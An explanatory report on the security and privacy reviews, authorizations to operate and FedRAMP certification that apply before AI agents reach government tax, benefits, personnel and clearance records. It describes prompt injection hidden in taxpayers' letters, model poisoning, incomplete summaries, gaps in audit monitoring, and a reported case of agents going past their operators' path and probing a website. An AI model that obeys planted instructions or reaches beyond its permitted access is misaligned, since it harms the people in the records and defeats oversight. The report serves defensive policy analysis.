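# Checks before AI agents are given access to sensitive government records

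## How an AI agent reaches a government record

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, that carries out a task in several steps by using software tools, without a person directing each step. Governments have started trying out agents on their databases of tax returns, benefit claims, staff files and security-clearance investigations. Unlike a chatbot without tools, which can work only with what a user pastes into it, an agent with a database tool can fetch a record itself and, if its account permits, change it.

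Read access is permission to retrieve records, while write access is permission to create, change or delete them. Agencies already make this distinction for people. US federal employees have read-only access to their own electronic personnel folders, while staff with assigned roles manage the data, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Electronic Official Personnel Folder (eOPF) Version 3.0 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2025). The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central human-resources agency, runs the folder system. OPM's *Agency Touchpoint March 2026* (2026) reminded agencies that an employee can sometimes see more documents in a folder than the human-resources staff can.

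Before an official grants an agent either permission, somebody has to supply assurance, which is evidence and argument that the system will behave acceptably in a stated use. Assurance for one use transfers poorly to another. For example, proof that an agent summarises letters accurately is weak evidence that it should be allowed to stop refunds.

### One request, from instruction to screen

Suppose a tax caseworker asks an AI agent to check whether a taxpayer's letter explains a change of address. The task takes six steps.

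1. The agent's software bundles the caseworker's words with standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends the bundle to the model. The model may run on the agency's own machines or in a vendor's cloud. Data can leave here, if the instruction contains a name or tax number and the host keeps a log.

2. The model writes a tool call, which is a structured request that other software carries out, such as a database query. The call is only text: the name of a tool, a taxpayer's number, perhaps a range of years. Since the model has no direct line to the database, ordinary software can still refuse the request at this point. If it doesn't, one wrong digit brings back a stranger's record.

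3. The software attaches a credential, meaning the password or digital token that identifies an account to the database. It may belong to the caseworker, or it may belong to a service account that the agent uses for everybody's cases. The database checks the account and knows nothing of the reason for the query. An agent whose service account covers every taxpayer can therefore read every taxpayer, including those whose files this caseworker has no right to open.

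4. The database runs the query. With read access, rows come back. With write access, a record can change here, and the log may show only that the service account changed it.

5. The rows go back to the model, which decides whether it needs another call. It may go round this loop dozens of times. Data leaves the database's own protections on every round, because the rows now sit wherever the model runs. If the agent also has a tool that faces outward, such as email or web search, the next call can carry the rows out of the agency altogether. A web search for a name and address discloses both to the search company.

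6. The answer appears on the screen and the caseworker acts on it. A record can change here even when the agent has read access only, because an employee who trusts a wrong summary will enter the wrong thing in the file.

The last step is easy to overlook. "Read-only" describes the permissions of the agent's account, and an agent with those permissions may still influence the records.

### Why neither a program nor an employee is a good comparison

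Tax agencies have used automated tools on returns for years. FedScoop reports that the AI inventory of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, includes a tool that weighs the output of several machine-learning models and flags possible fraud for a person to review. Developers of a conventional program like this decide in advance which data it will read and what it will do with them, so a reviewer can inspect its queries before any run. An AI agent writes its queries only after it receives a case. The reviewer can inspect the agent's tools and the limits on its account beforehand, but has to test or guess what the model will do within those limits.

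Like an employee with the same login, an AI agent chooses its queries as a case develops. One difference is that a model receives its instructions and its evidence through the same channel, as text, and some of that text comes from untrusted sources. If a letter ordered the office to release a refund, a clerk would dismiss it or call the fraud team, but a model might follow the order. This weakness is known as prompt injection.

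An agent also works faster than a clerk. A new clerk who misunderstands a type of document will get dozens of cases wrong before a colleague notices, while an agent can make the same mistake on the whole queue overnight.

An IRS employee who looks up a neighbour's return out of curiosity commits a federal crime and can lose the job, but no one can punish an agent. An agency can cut off a model's access, and a developer can retrain it, but those are repairs, and nobody should count on the prospect of them as a deterrent. An agent may also leave the path its operators laid out. DiMolfetta (2026) reported one such case in *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website*.

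The usual remedy is to have a person check the output, but this uses the staff time that the agency bought the agent to save, and some agencies are already short of staff. An information-technology official at the US Agriculture Department called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, October 2026). The IRS is in a similar position. It made more than 4,000 hires in 2026 but had cut more than a quarter of its workforce the year before, and its headcount has barely changed (Heckman, *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce*, 2026).

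### Four kinds of record

What a mistake costs depends on the record.

| Record | If the wrong person reads it | If someone wrongly changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Tax | A thief learns the income, employer and tax numbers needed to file a false return in the victim's name | A refund stops or goes to the wrong bank account, or an honest filer acquires a fraud marker |
| Benefits | A diagnosis or home address reaches an employer, an insurer or a violent former partner | Payments stop for someone who lives on them |
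| Personnel | Pay, family beneficiaries and military papers reach a fraudster or a foreign intelligence service | A wrong grade or start date cuts pay, or cuts a pension decades later |
| Security | Debts, foreign relatives or past drug use give a foreign service material for blackmail | An honest employee loses a clearance and the job with it, or a spy keeps both |

Read access is not necessarily safer than write access, particularly for security files. An agency can correct an altered record if it kept the old value and somebody notices the change, but it cannot undo a disclosure.

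It is hard to establish from outside how much access agents already have to these records. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, counted 126 AI uses at the IRS in June 2025, up from 10 in August 2022. Of the 126, 43 concerned tax compliance and fraud, and 77 were still in development. But 65 were either too sensitive for public reporting or exempt from it as research, so public examples give only a lower bound. The word "agent" is also imprecise. FedScoop's *Workday Government has Trump’s HR overhaul in mind* (2026) describes agents as tools that carry out specific programmed tasks autonomously, which would also describe a lot of older automation.

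#### Tax: the IRS fraud-case pilot

The clearest current example is an IRS pilot that Jim Clifford, the agency's director of return integrity and compliance services, described at a conference on 13 November 2026. FedScoop's *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases* (2026) reports that the agent comes in late in the process. Machine-learning models first flag returns with anomalies. The IRS then groups these returns and checks them against other data for a high risk of identity theft or fraud. Clifford thinks the agency is already fairly good at this part.

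The slow part follows, when the IRS writes to the taxpayer and the taxpayer replies, sometimes at length. Here the agent would organise the correspondence, read and summarise the pages the taxpayer sent, "build a case" and hand it to an employee for a decision. Clifford said people would still make the judgements. He gave no date for deployment. The IRS intends to extend the tool to other parts of the agency after successful testing.

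There is a real problem for the tool to solve. Identity-theft cases took 20 months on average to resolve in 2025, according to a National Taxpayer Advocate figure cited in Bloomberg Law's *IRS Prevents Loss of $7 Billion With Identity Theft Detection*. Many of the people waiting have done nothing wrong. Of the returns that the IRS's identity-theft filters selected in the 2024 processing year, 52 percent were legitimate. This is consistent with Clifford's figure that the IRS is 99 percent accurate in thwarting attempted refund fraud, because a filter can stop nearly all fraudulent returns and still delay more legitimate returns than fraudulent ones.

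Kerry Thornhill, who studies how people can challenge institutions' decisions about them, examines Clifford's account in Contestability's *The IRS says an AI agent will “build a case”* (2026). The account does not establish whether the employee gets the taxpayer's original pages or only the summary, whether the IRS keeps the summary and a note of the tool's version, how anyone would detect an omission, or even whether the pilot touches live cases yet. Thornhill imagines a filer who explains that she has moved and encloses a lease, a utility bill and a letter from her employer. The agent changes nothing in any database, but its summary says only that she provided address documents. The employee, working through a queue, leaves the hold in place, and the filer has no way of learning that the employer's letter never reached the person who decided.

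The agency has used agents before. In November 2025, Axios' *IRS deploys AI agents* (2025) reported that it was deploying agents from the software company Salesforce. Gizmodo summarised their uses as case summaries and document searches. A Salesforce executive said the agents could not make final decisions or pay out funds, which limits their write access but does not specify how much they may read.

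#### Benefits

No comparable agent is publicly visible in benefits work, though some of the infrastructure for one is in place. The Social Security Administration can now get a disability claimant's complete, structured medical records within seconds or minutes, an official told Robles (2026) in *Social Security expands electronic health record sharing*. A database tool needs records that arrive quickly and in a fixed format. Software also handles many of the agency's telephone calls. In the 2026 fiscal year, call routing and voice recognition handled 40 percent of calls to its national number, according to *Social Security Administration Reports Best Performance in Agency History* (2026). The same release reports a backlog of 911,000 initial disability claims, which is a reason to expect that someone will propose an agent soon.

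#### Personnel

A federal personnel folder holds an employee's job history, grades and pay, military discharge papers, and choices of health insurance and life-insurance beneficiary, according to OPM's *Privacy Impact Assessment Electronic Official Personnel Folder System (eOPF)* (2023). MeriTalk reported that OPM announced in April 2025 that it would use AI to check the accuracy of these folders. OPM promised to run audit checks before deployment and to email any employee whose record changed in a way that produced a corrected form. The promised email implies that the AI's findings could lead to changes in records, whether a person or the AI made the final entry. Public reporting does not show that the tool ever went into use.

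OPM launched a chatbot in October 2026. FedScoop's *OPM launches beta AI chatbot for federal workforce data* (2026) explains that it answers questions using public workforce statistics. A leak from it would therefore reveal very little.

In March 2027, the human-resources software company Workday plans to start selling agencies an agent that comes much closer to write access. It will automate the processing of hiring, promotion, transfer and separation, and agencies will be able to switch it on or off. How many records it will reach is uncertain. Oracle (2026), a competitor, announced in June that it had won the $395.8 million contract for a single personnel system that will cover more than two million federal employees and replace over 100 separate systems. Workday's agent may therefore be limited to agencies that already use the company's software, such as the Department of Energy. Once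 the records are in a single system, one misconfigured account could give any later agent access to the files of the whole civilian workforce.

#### Security

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency investigates people who need access to classified information. Its vetting services support more than 4 million federal personnel, according to Overbaugh's testimony to a House committee (*Overbaugh Written Statement*, 2026). The Defense Department has been developing a system for this work since 2016, to serve most federal agencies and more than 13,000 industry organisations (GAO, *Personnel Vetting*, 2026).

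In June 2026 Mark Nehmer, an analytics chief at the agency, said that AI could cut parts of the vetting process from months to hours. Defense One's *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (2026) quotes him as wanting AI to make "little tiny decisions" and then pass a package of evidence to a senior analyst. He did not name the systems, and they may not be agents in the strict sense. The arrangement is much like the IRS one, with a person making a decision from a file that software put together. If the AI decides that a foreign bank account isn't relevant, the analyst may never learn of it. Graham (2026) reported in October, in *Meet the agency using AI to screen grant applicants*, that the Transportation Department uses AI to screen research grant applicants for links to foreign adversaries.

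### An invented example

Public accounts of real deployments leave out most of what an official would need to know, including the agent's permissions, so this section uses an invented example. In it, a tax agency whose filters flag 200,000 returns a year is considering two versions of an agent.

Version A reads the taxpayer's reply and five database tables: identity and address history, the return, income reports from employers and banks, earlier correspondence, and refund status. It then drafts a case summary for an employee, and it has no write access.

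Version B does all of that and can also place a hold on a refund.

Either version handles 800 cases a day, or 200,000 over a year of 250 working days. If it opens each table once per case, it makes a million look-ups a year. If one case in a hundred goes wrong, 2,000 taxpayers are affected each year. In Version A, each of the 2,000 bad summaries goes to an employee, who may catch the error. Spending ten minutes checking each case would take about 33,000 hours a year, which is full-time work for about 19 people. In Version B, a wrong hold takes effect at once, and the taxpayer may be the first to notice.

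The added permission is modest, because a hold is reversible and moves no money. Version B would be far more dangerous if it could release refunds or change bank details. But a month's delay will still hurt a family that was counting on the refund for rent, and the evidence that justified Version A doesn't cover holds.

### The checks, in the order an agency meets them

In the United States the order is roughly as follows, although agencies often run several of these at once.

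1. FedRAMP certification, a reusable finding that a cloud service meets federal security requirements. The vendor usually obtains it before the agency buys anything.
2. Privacy review, which covers what personal data the agency may use and for what purpose. OPM could not complete tests of its folder-checking tool on actual data until it had updated its privacy assessment, Fox News reported.
3. Approval of the particular AI use. The IRS policy on AI governance, for instance, calls for an inventory of uses, independent review of those with a high impact on people, and certification of high-impact pilots.
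4. Technical permissions, which fix the tables, tools and actions that the agent's account can reach.
5. Tests of the model's behaviour, by its developer, the agency or an outside evaluator.
6. The authorization to operate, a senior official's signed acceptance of the risk of running the system.
7. Trial operation, in which employees approve the agent's actions on real cases and the agency can still withdraw its access.

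## The authorization to operate

The authorization to operate (ATO) comes after most of the other checks. Work towards it starts much earlier, because the senior official who signs it bases the decision on a file that other people must assemble first.

### Where the duty comes from

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA) makes the head of each agency responsible for protecting the agency's information in proportion to the risk. This duty covers systems that contractors run for the agency, so an agency that rents a model from a vendor is still responsible. Under FISMA, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, writes federal security standards. Circular A-130, a policy of the White House's Office of Management and Budget, requires agencies to follow the seven-step procedure in NIST's *Risk Management Framework for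 Information Systems and Organizations* (2018). NIST's standards apply to national security systems only if the officials in charge of those systems agree, so some security-clearance databases may follow other rules.

The authorizing official, who must be a government employee, signs the authorization and is the only person in the agency who can accept the risk. A deputy may do all the preparatory work but may not make the decision or sign it. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which administers the largest federal health benefits, gives the role to its chief information officer. Elsewhere the official often controls the system's budget or runs the programme that uses it. Such a person understands what the system is for, but also stands to gain from the staff time an agent would save. NIST tells agencies to avoid conflicts of interest when one person holds several roles, but it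 expressly allows the head of a programme to be the authorizing official.

### From proposal to signature

| Step | Who leads | What results |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Agency leaders, then the system owner and the authorizing official | A risk strategy, a boundary around the system, a list of the information inside it and a first risk assessment |
| Categorize | The system owner and the owner of the information | A description of the system and an impact rating, which the authorizing official approves |
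| Select | The system owner, with security and privacy specialists | Security and privacy plans that list the chosen controls, and a monitoring strategy |
| Implement | The system owner | Revised plans that record what the staff actually built |
| Assess | A control assessor | Assessment reports, from which the system owner draws up a plan to fix the weaknesses |
| Authorize | The authorizing official | A signed decision |
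| Monitor | The system owner, assessor and authorizing official | Updated reports and a continued, revised or withdrawn authorization |

A security control is a required safeguard, such as logging or account management. The system owner is the official who buys, runs and maintains the system, and usually decides which accounts can access it.

For an AI agent, a lot depends on where the authorizing official draws the boundary in the first step. The tax agency in the invented example could treat its proposed agent, which would summarise taxpayers' letters, as a new system with its own file or as a new feature of its existing case-management system. In the second case, NIST lets the agency reassess only the controls that the change affects and reuse earlier results for the rest. That is sensible for a new search screen, but with an agent it could mean that nobody rechecks database permissions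 the agency set years ago for people. If the model runs in a vendor's cloud, some of the evidence will also come from outside the agency, usually through a FedRAMP certification.

The file that reaches the authorizing official contains an executive summary, the security and privacy plans, the assessment reports, and the plan for fixing weaknesses. When the system handles personal data, the agency's senior privacy official reviews the file first. The authorizing official decides how independent the assessor must be and can ask for any further evidence. An official could therefore insist on seeing tests of an agent's behaviour, but the standard file doesn't include them.

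The decision can be short. The official states whether the system may run, on what conditions and until when, and may list events that would require a new decision. The conditions can limit the number of users, the hours of use or the functions, and can require extra logging. For Version A of the tax agent, which reads records but cannot change them, the official might authorize use for 90 days, limit it to twenty caseworkers and require a log of every tool call. If the official finds the risk unacceptable and there is no quick way to reduce it, the official refuses authorization, and the system stops operating if it is already running.

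### After the signature

An ATO traditionally expires on a fixed date, and the agency then repeats the review. NIST encourages agencies to move to ongoing authorization, in which the official reviews new monitoring results at set intervals and the authorization may not need an expiry date. A system qualifies only after one complete review from scratch, and only if the agency monitors the system's controls well enough to support later decisions. The official can rescind an authorization if the agency lets the monitoring lapse or breaks the conditions. A new official who takes over the post reviews the file and signs again, so that a current official is always accountable for the risk.

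One event that triggers an earlier review is a "significant change", which NIST defines as a change likely to substantively affect the system's security or privacy. NIST's examples include an upgraded application, a new type of information and a different way of processing personal data. Each agency sets its own criteria, and NIST expects routine monitoring to deal with most changes.

Moving from Version A to Version B, which can also place holds on refunds, would plausibly count as a significant change. But if the agency rewrote the agent's standing instructions so that it summarised each letter in 50 words instead of 200, this would probably look like routine maintenance, although a shorter summary leaves out more of what the taxpayer sent. A model update raises the same difficulty.

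### Rating the tax agent

The second step, categorization, determines how many controls a system needs. Agencies use a short NIST standard from 2004, Federal Information Processing Standard 199 (FIPS 199). It covers three kinds of loss:

- confidentiality: the wrong person reads the information
- integrity: someone or something wrongly changes or destroys it
- availability: the people who need it can't get it

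The agency rates each as low, moderate or high. Low means a limited adverse effect on the agency or on individuals. Moderate means a serious effect, such as significant financial loss or an injury that does not threaten life. High means a severe or catastrophic one, such as a death, or an agency that can no longer perform one of its primary functions. The system as a whole then takes the highest of the three ratings:

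system rating = max(confidentiality, integrity, availability)

These ratings describe how bad a loss would be. How likely it is comes into the later risk assessment.

For Version A, moderate is a reasonable confidentiality rating, because a leak from the five tables it reads would expose people to identity theft, which is serious but rarely life-threatening. A higher rating is also possible, because the records include home addresses, and a leaked address could be fatal for a person hiding from a violent former partner. The agency could rate integrity low on the grounds that Version A changes no records and employees can always check the letter. If they rarely do, moderate would be more accurate. Availability is low, because staff can read the letters themselves without the agent. The overall rating is moderate.

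Version B's effect on the rating depends on which returns its tool can place on hold. If the refund system accepts holds only on returns that the agency's filters have already flagged, the worst failure would delay refunds for many households and take months to clear up. That raises the integrity rating from low to moderate, but the overall rating stays at moderate because confidentiality was already rated moderate.

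If the refund system accepts a hold on any taxpayer's number, a compromised or badly malfunctioning agent could freeze refunds across the country during the filing season. Paying refunds is one of the agency's primary functions, so the integrity rating rises to high, which raises the whole system's rating to high.

| | Version A | Version B, flagged returns only | Version B, any refund |
|---|---|---|---|
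| Confidentiality | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Integrity | Low | Moderate | High |
| Availability | Low | Low | Low |
| **System rating** | **Moderate** | **Moderate** | **High** |

The rating determines the agency's starting set of controls, called a baseline. NIST publishes one baseline for each level, drawn from its catalogue, SP 800-53. The high baseline adds several safeguards that matter for an agent with write access. One is non-repudiation, meaning evidence strong enough that a person, or a process acting for that person, cannot plausibly deny taking an action. Another is a separate environment for testing changes before they go live. A third is an automatic response when software or data has changed without permission.

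An agency can add any of these to a moderate system, but the rating method does not require them. Under the take-the-highest rule, write access affects the baseline only when it raises integrity above the other two ratings. Although the first form of Version B can stop a family's refund, it starts with the same controls as an agent without that ability.

### What an assessor can verify

SP 800-53 groups its controls into 20 families, and assessors check the controls by reading documents, interviewing staff and running tests. Six of the families are especially relevant to agents. The controls in these six work best with a conventional program, which does what its code specifies, or with an employee, who can explain an action and be held accountable for it.

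**Access control** is the most straightforward to assess. An assessor can read the list of tables open to Version A's account, try to query a table that isn't on the list, and confirm that the database blocks the query. This test shows which records the agent can reach, but not which of them it will open, or why. For a conventional program, the code determines this, and for a clerk, the agency relies on training and the threat of dismissal. In a draft for its AI project, NIST (2026) applies least privilege, the rule that an account should have only the permissions its task requires, to AI agents as well as people. It also suggests giving each automated service its own identity and restricting its account to specific datasets.

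**Identification and authentication** controls establish who is using an account. An assessor can check that the agent has its own credential, that the credential expires, and that the system ties each request to the caseworker who started the task. But the assessor can't establish whose instructions the agent was following. If the agent follows a prompt injection in a taxpayer's letter, the resulting query still carries a valid credential and the caseworker's name. NIST already counts a process acting on behalf of a person as a "system user". It also expects users to follow the agency's policies and report suspicious behaviour, but an agency cannot hold software to those duties as it can an employee.

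**Audit** controls produce logs. The assessor runs a query, finds the entry and confirms that it records the time, account and result. If an entry looks odd, an investigator can normally read the program's code or ask the employee for a reason. An agent's log might record that it opened a taxpayer's employment history four times but not why. Volume is also a problem, because at a million look-ups a year, a reviewer who spent ten seconds on each would need about 2,800 hours. In practice the agency will sample the log or search it with software, and both methods work better for unusual queries than for ordinary-looking ones made for a bad reason.

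**Configuration management** means keeping a record of the approved set-up and controlling changes to it. An assessor can check the running agent's model version, standing instructions and list of tools against that record. A developer can usually trace the effects of a small edit to ordinary software, but NIST warns that minor configuration changes could significantly alter the behaviour of predictive AI, which forecasts outcomes from past data. Its draft would widen the required analysis of each change to include how the model behaves. That would be an improvement, provided the agency has a test that can detect changes in behaviour.

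**System and information integrity** includes checking whether inputs break a rule. For example, the assessor can submit a tax number with too many digits and see whether the software rejects it. The NIST draft proposes that software should screen incoming data for commands, much as it screens for SQL injection, an attack that hides database commands in a web form. Instructions that redirect an agent are harder to filter because they can be ordinary English in an ordinary letter, without the fixed grammar that lets a filter recognize database commands.

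Supply chain controls concern where components come from. An assessor can read the contract, identify the supplier and, if the agency holds a copy of the model, check that nobody has altered the file. These checks don't show what the model learned in training. *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI* (Pillitteri and Vassilev, 2025) uses the example of model poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model to create errors or hidden backdoors, and lists eleven controls for it, including least privilege, integrity checks and supply-chain processes. Those controls make tampering harder and may reveal it afterwards. But if an attacker corrupted the model at the developer before delivery, the file would still pass every authenticity check at the agency.

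### NIST's project to adapt the catalogue

NIST has recognised that agencies need more specific guidance, and on 14 August 2025 it published a concept paper for Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS). An overlay adapts NIST's catalogue of security controls to a particular technology or setting. It can add, remove or reword controls and set values that the catalogue leaves to each agency, such as how often to scan for vulnerabilities.

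In September 2026 President Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence", and agencies now have to write "super intelligence" or "SI", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026) uses the project's new name, COSIS. Confusingly, "SI" was already the catalogue's code for the system and information integrity family.

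NIST plans overlays for five uses: generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, systems of several agents, and the work of AI developers. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes agent systems only in general terms. ExecutiveGov gives the example of an office assistant that creates calendar entries, a much less sensitive task than handling tax files.

Using several agents together creates additional problems, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, traces to trust and communication between the agents. In a tax office, for example, one agent might read letters and pass its findings to a second agent that queries the database. An instruction hidden in a letter would then reach the second agent as a message from a trusted source.

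The overlays add to an existing security programme. In its January 2026 outline, NIST assumes that an organisation has rated its AI system moderate and has already put the moderate baseline in place. It asked for comments on this assumption and intends to revisit it. The assumption fits Version A but not the form of Version B that can hold any refund. The owners of that form would have to combine the overlay with the high baseline themselves.

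NIST has made slow progress on the overlays. It first aimed to issue a draft for public comment early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. The January outline moved the date to the third quarter of that fiscal year, ending in June 2026. It also put the agent overlays last in the series and scheduled the final versions of all volumes for 2027, if resources allow. As of 20 October 2026, the NIST project page listed the concept paper and the outline, but no public draft of any overlay. The outline covers predictive AI rather than agents, and its two worked examples are predicting equipment failures and screening job applicants. It does include a useful sentence about least privilege for AI agents.

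NIST says that organisations will not be required to use the finished overlays. Until the overlays are finished, an authorizing official deciding whether to approve an agent works from the general catalogue.

### Is the existing process enough?

One view is that the general catalogue of controls is sufficient for AI agents. NIST calls its framework technology neutral and suitable for any type of system without modification. Pillitteri and Vassilev expect the controls for AI to be "largely similar" to those for other software. The way agents work gives this view some support, because ordinary software carries out their tool calls. A database that refuses every query outside five tables will do so whether the model works correctly, makes a mistake or is under an attacker's influence. An assessor can test that refusal without understanding the model.

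People who take this view can add that federal systems already have many thousands of human users whose behaviour no assessor can predict, and that officials authorize those systems anyway by limiting what each account can do and watching for misuse. The authorizing official can also grant a short authorization, restrict functions or ask for more evidence. A separate regime for agents would take years to write, and models might have changed by the time it was ready.

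The opposing view is that the process certifies the boundary around an agent, not the agent's conduct inside it. NIST describes information security as protection against unauthorized access, use, disclosure, disruption, modification or destruction, but much of what can go wrong with an agent involves authorized actions. In Kerry Thornhill's imagined case of the incomplete summary, the account had permission to read the taxpayer's letter, and there may be nothing wrong with the log or the software. An assessor could find every security control working as intended while the taxpayer's refund stays on hold.

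NIST partly concedes this. It acknowledges in its framework that some privacy risks, such as those from poor-quality personal data, come from authorized activity beyond the scope of information security, and it assigns them to the agency's privacy staff. The 2025 concept paper, as quoted in Cybersecurity Dive, also said that AI systems are mostly software but "introduce different security challenges than traditional software". In their slides, Pillitteri and Vassilev list "Misaligned Objects" (presumably objectives) alongside prompt injection among the risks of generative AI. Their worked example is model poisoning, so the slides don't show which controls would address a model that pursues the wrong goal.

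The comparison with human staff also has limits, because an agency can't discipline an AI agent and every copy of the agent can make the same mistake.

Each view is right about a different harm. The existing process handles disclosure fairly well. If assessors have tested the limits on Version A's account and its routes out of the agency, the official knows the most that a misbehaving agent could leak, without having to trust the model. The process provides much less evidence about errors in the agent's work. The official has to judge the risk to individuals as well as to the agency, including the risk to a family whose refund is wrongly delayed. But the standard file reports on controls, and none of the controls described above tests whether a summary is faithful, so an official who wants that evidence has to know to ask for it.

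### The Australian version

Australia's process, set out in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Information Security Manual*, draws on NIST's framework and also ends with an authorising officer who accepts the risk and grants an authorisation to operate. The main difference for an agent is how controls are chosen. The manual marks each control with the security classifications it applies to, such as OFFICIAL: Sensitive or PROTECTED, which Australian agencies assign according to the harm that disclosing the information would do.

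Version B discloses nothing that Version A doesn't, so its power to place holds would not change the classification. The list of applicable controls would stay the same even if the agent could freeze every refund in the country. An Australian agency also sets security objectives for integrity and availability and can tailor its controls to meet them, so a careful authorising officer could still require more for Version B. In the American system, a high integrity rating would automatically bring in the stronger baseline.

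## What a FedRAMP certification vouches for

If an agent's model runs in a vendor's cloud, the agency can't easily inspect the vendor's staff, data centres or software. If every agency sent the vendor its own questionnaire, the vendor would answer much the same questions dozens of times. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), part of the General Services Administration (GSA), exists so that a vendor can go through one security assessment and every agency can reuse the result.

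A certification means that the evidence from this assessment is adequate for agencies to use when deciding whether to grant an authorization to operate (ATO). FedRAMP does not grant ATOs itself, and it does not accept risk on an agency's behalf. Its certification is easy to confuse with an ATO because FedRAMP called it an "authorization" until May 2026, and many people still do.

The Office of Management and Budget set the current policy in July 2024 with memorandum M-24-15, which replaced all earlier FedRAMP policy. According to FedRAMP, the memorandum aims to expand the list of available services rapidly, partly by automating reviews. GSA announced a faster route to certification, FedRAMP 20x, in March 2025. FedRAMP published its Consolidated Rules for 2026 on 24 June 2026. Vendors could adopt the rules early from 4 July, and they become mandatory on 1 January 2027, FedScoop reported.

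### Classes and routes

The new rules replace the old levels of low, moderate and high with four classes, A to D. FedRAMP's *Choosing a Certification Class* says the classes "loosely align" with the old levels. FedRAMP assigns the class according to how much information the vendor has agreed to supply, so a higher class does not mean a more secure service. A vendor with excellent security may stop at Class A or B to keep its prices down.

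| Class | Nearest old level | What FedRAMP presumes it is adequate for |
|---|---|---|
| A | None (entry level) | Pilots, testing and very low-risk uses, such as processing public information |
| B | Low | Most low-impact systems, and some moderate or high ones with compensating controls |
| C | Moderate | Most low- or moderate-impact systems, and some high ones with compensating controls |
| D | High | Most systems at any level |

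The agency still gives its own system an impact rating. Version A of the invented tax agent is rated moderate, so it would normally fit a Class C service. Class C might also be enough for the high-rated form of Version B, which can hold any refund, if the agency added compensating controls (substitute safeguards). For example, the refund system could limit the agent's account to ten holds an hour.

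There are two routes to certification. The older one, Rev5, treats commercial services the way the government treats its own systems, and typically requires the vendor to build a separate government version of its product. The other, 20x, is for services built on cloud infrastructure that FedRAMP has already certified, and the vendor can usually offer its ordinary commercial product. Vendors can apply directly to FedRAMP under 20x, while under Rev5 they usually need an agency to review the service and grant an authorization to operate (ATO) first. FedRAMP is winding down Rev5, but 20x does not yet offer Class D certification.

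### What the assessment examines

Under the older approach, vendors described their security in narrative paragraphs. The 20x route uses Key Security Indicators, which are statements about the service that vendors must support with evidence, much of it from automated monitoring. One indicator is that each user or device can reach only the resources it needs. The change helps agencies that rely on the certification, because a written description can stay the same for years while the settings it describes change.

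FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) groups the indicators under ten headings:

- cybersecurity education
- change management
- cloud architecture
- identity and access
- incident response
- monitoring and logging
- policy and inventory
- recovery planning
- supply chain risk
- service configuration

None of these headings concerns how a model behaves. Several indicators matter for an agent, such as limits on network traffic and secure login for accounts used by software, but they apply to the vendor's service. The agency is responsible for securing its own tax database and the account the AI agent uses there.

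The indicator closest to a test of behaviour calls for automated testing of changes as the vendor deploys them. A vendor could use this testing to give each new model letters containing hidden instructions and count how often the model obeys them. The indicator doesn't require this, and a vendor could plausibly satisfy it by testing only whether the new model runs, responds and keeps its logs.

Many products an agency might buy, such as case-management software, use another company's model. FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026) requires vendors to document outside resources that could affect federal customer data, including how and why they use each one and what they do to reduce the risk. Since 2 November 2026, the public listing for each product has also shown its third-party resources and whether each has its own certification. An agency can therefore find out whose service its records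 might pass through, but not much about how reliably the model handles them.

### The fast track for AI

In August 2025 FedRAMP began to move certain AI services to the front of the queue. The fast track is for conversational AI that federal workers would use routinely. FedRAMP (2025) lists five entry criteria:

1. The service has features that large organisations need, including single sign-on, automated management of user accounts, access based on a user's role, and real-time analytics.
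2. The vendor guarantees data separation and protection.
3. At least five of the large agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act want the service, or the council of federal chief information officers recommends it.
4. Agencies can buy it through GSA's main purchasing schedule.
5. The vendor can meet the 20x requirements within two months of acceptance.

The data-separation criterion requires that model information from training on customer data not leave the customer's environment without the customer's permission. Otherwise, if a vendor trained a shared model on one agency's tax files, the model might later reproduce a taxpayer's details for somebody else. But the criterion doesn't cover records that an agent reads during a case and then discloses through one of its tools.

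No criterion requires a test of the model's behaviour. In 2024, under an earlier scheme for emerging technology, FedRAMP collected model cards, which are developers' summaries of what a model is for and how it performed in tests. It said it used them to confirm what type of capability a service offered, not to assess performance. FedRAMP (2026) records in its change log that it removed the page for that scheme on 28 January 2025, under an executive order that rescinded earlier policies. The 2025 criteria don't mention model cards, so FedRAMP now asks for slightly less information about the model on the fast track than it did under the earlier scheme.

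FedRAMP added ChatGPT Enterprise to the fast track in September 2025, and it was still the only service on the list in June 2026. The ordinary 20x indicators don't require behavioural tests either, so the fast track alone doesn't explain their absence.

### Who had a certification in November 2026

Perplexity, which sells an AI search engine, received the first full 20x Class C certification under the new rules in the autumn of 2026. Will (2026), in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification*, reported on 3 November that ChatGPT had a Class C certification from the 20x pilot and Google's Gemini for Government had a Class B one. Seven products had the new entry-level Class A, and nearly 100 more, including some from Anthropic, had started the process. FedRAMP wants to certify thousands eventually.

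Two services in the same class can expose an agency to different risks. Perplexity says its certified service includes live web search. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP* explains that search in the government version of ChatGPT uses stored copies of web pages. The difference matters for an agent that reads tax records, because a live search can disclose them.

### What an agency may ask a vendor for

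Each agency must complete its own ATO for a system that uses a certified service. But M-24-15 establishes a "presumption of adequacy", under which agencies should treat the certification as sufficient evidence of the service's security unless they have a reason not to.

FedRAMP (2026) prohibits agencies from requiring information or materials from a certified vendor beyond those that FedRAMP requires, unless the head of the agency or an authorized delegate determines that there is a "demonstrable need" and notifies FedRAMP. Agencies may still ask general questions or seek clarification about the material in the certification package.

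According to guidance from CMS, the health-benefits agency, any agency that rejects a certification as inadequate and issues a new authorization must explain why it found the earlier package insufficient. It must also tell FedRAMP about the deficiency. FedRAMP's director then decides whether the agency's additional needs call for further work on the certification.

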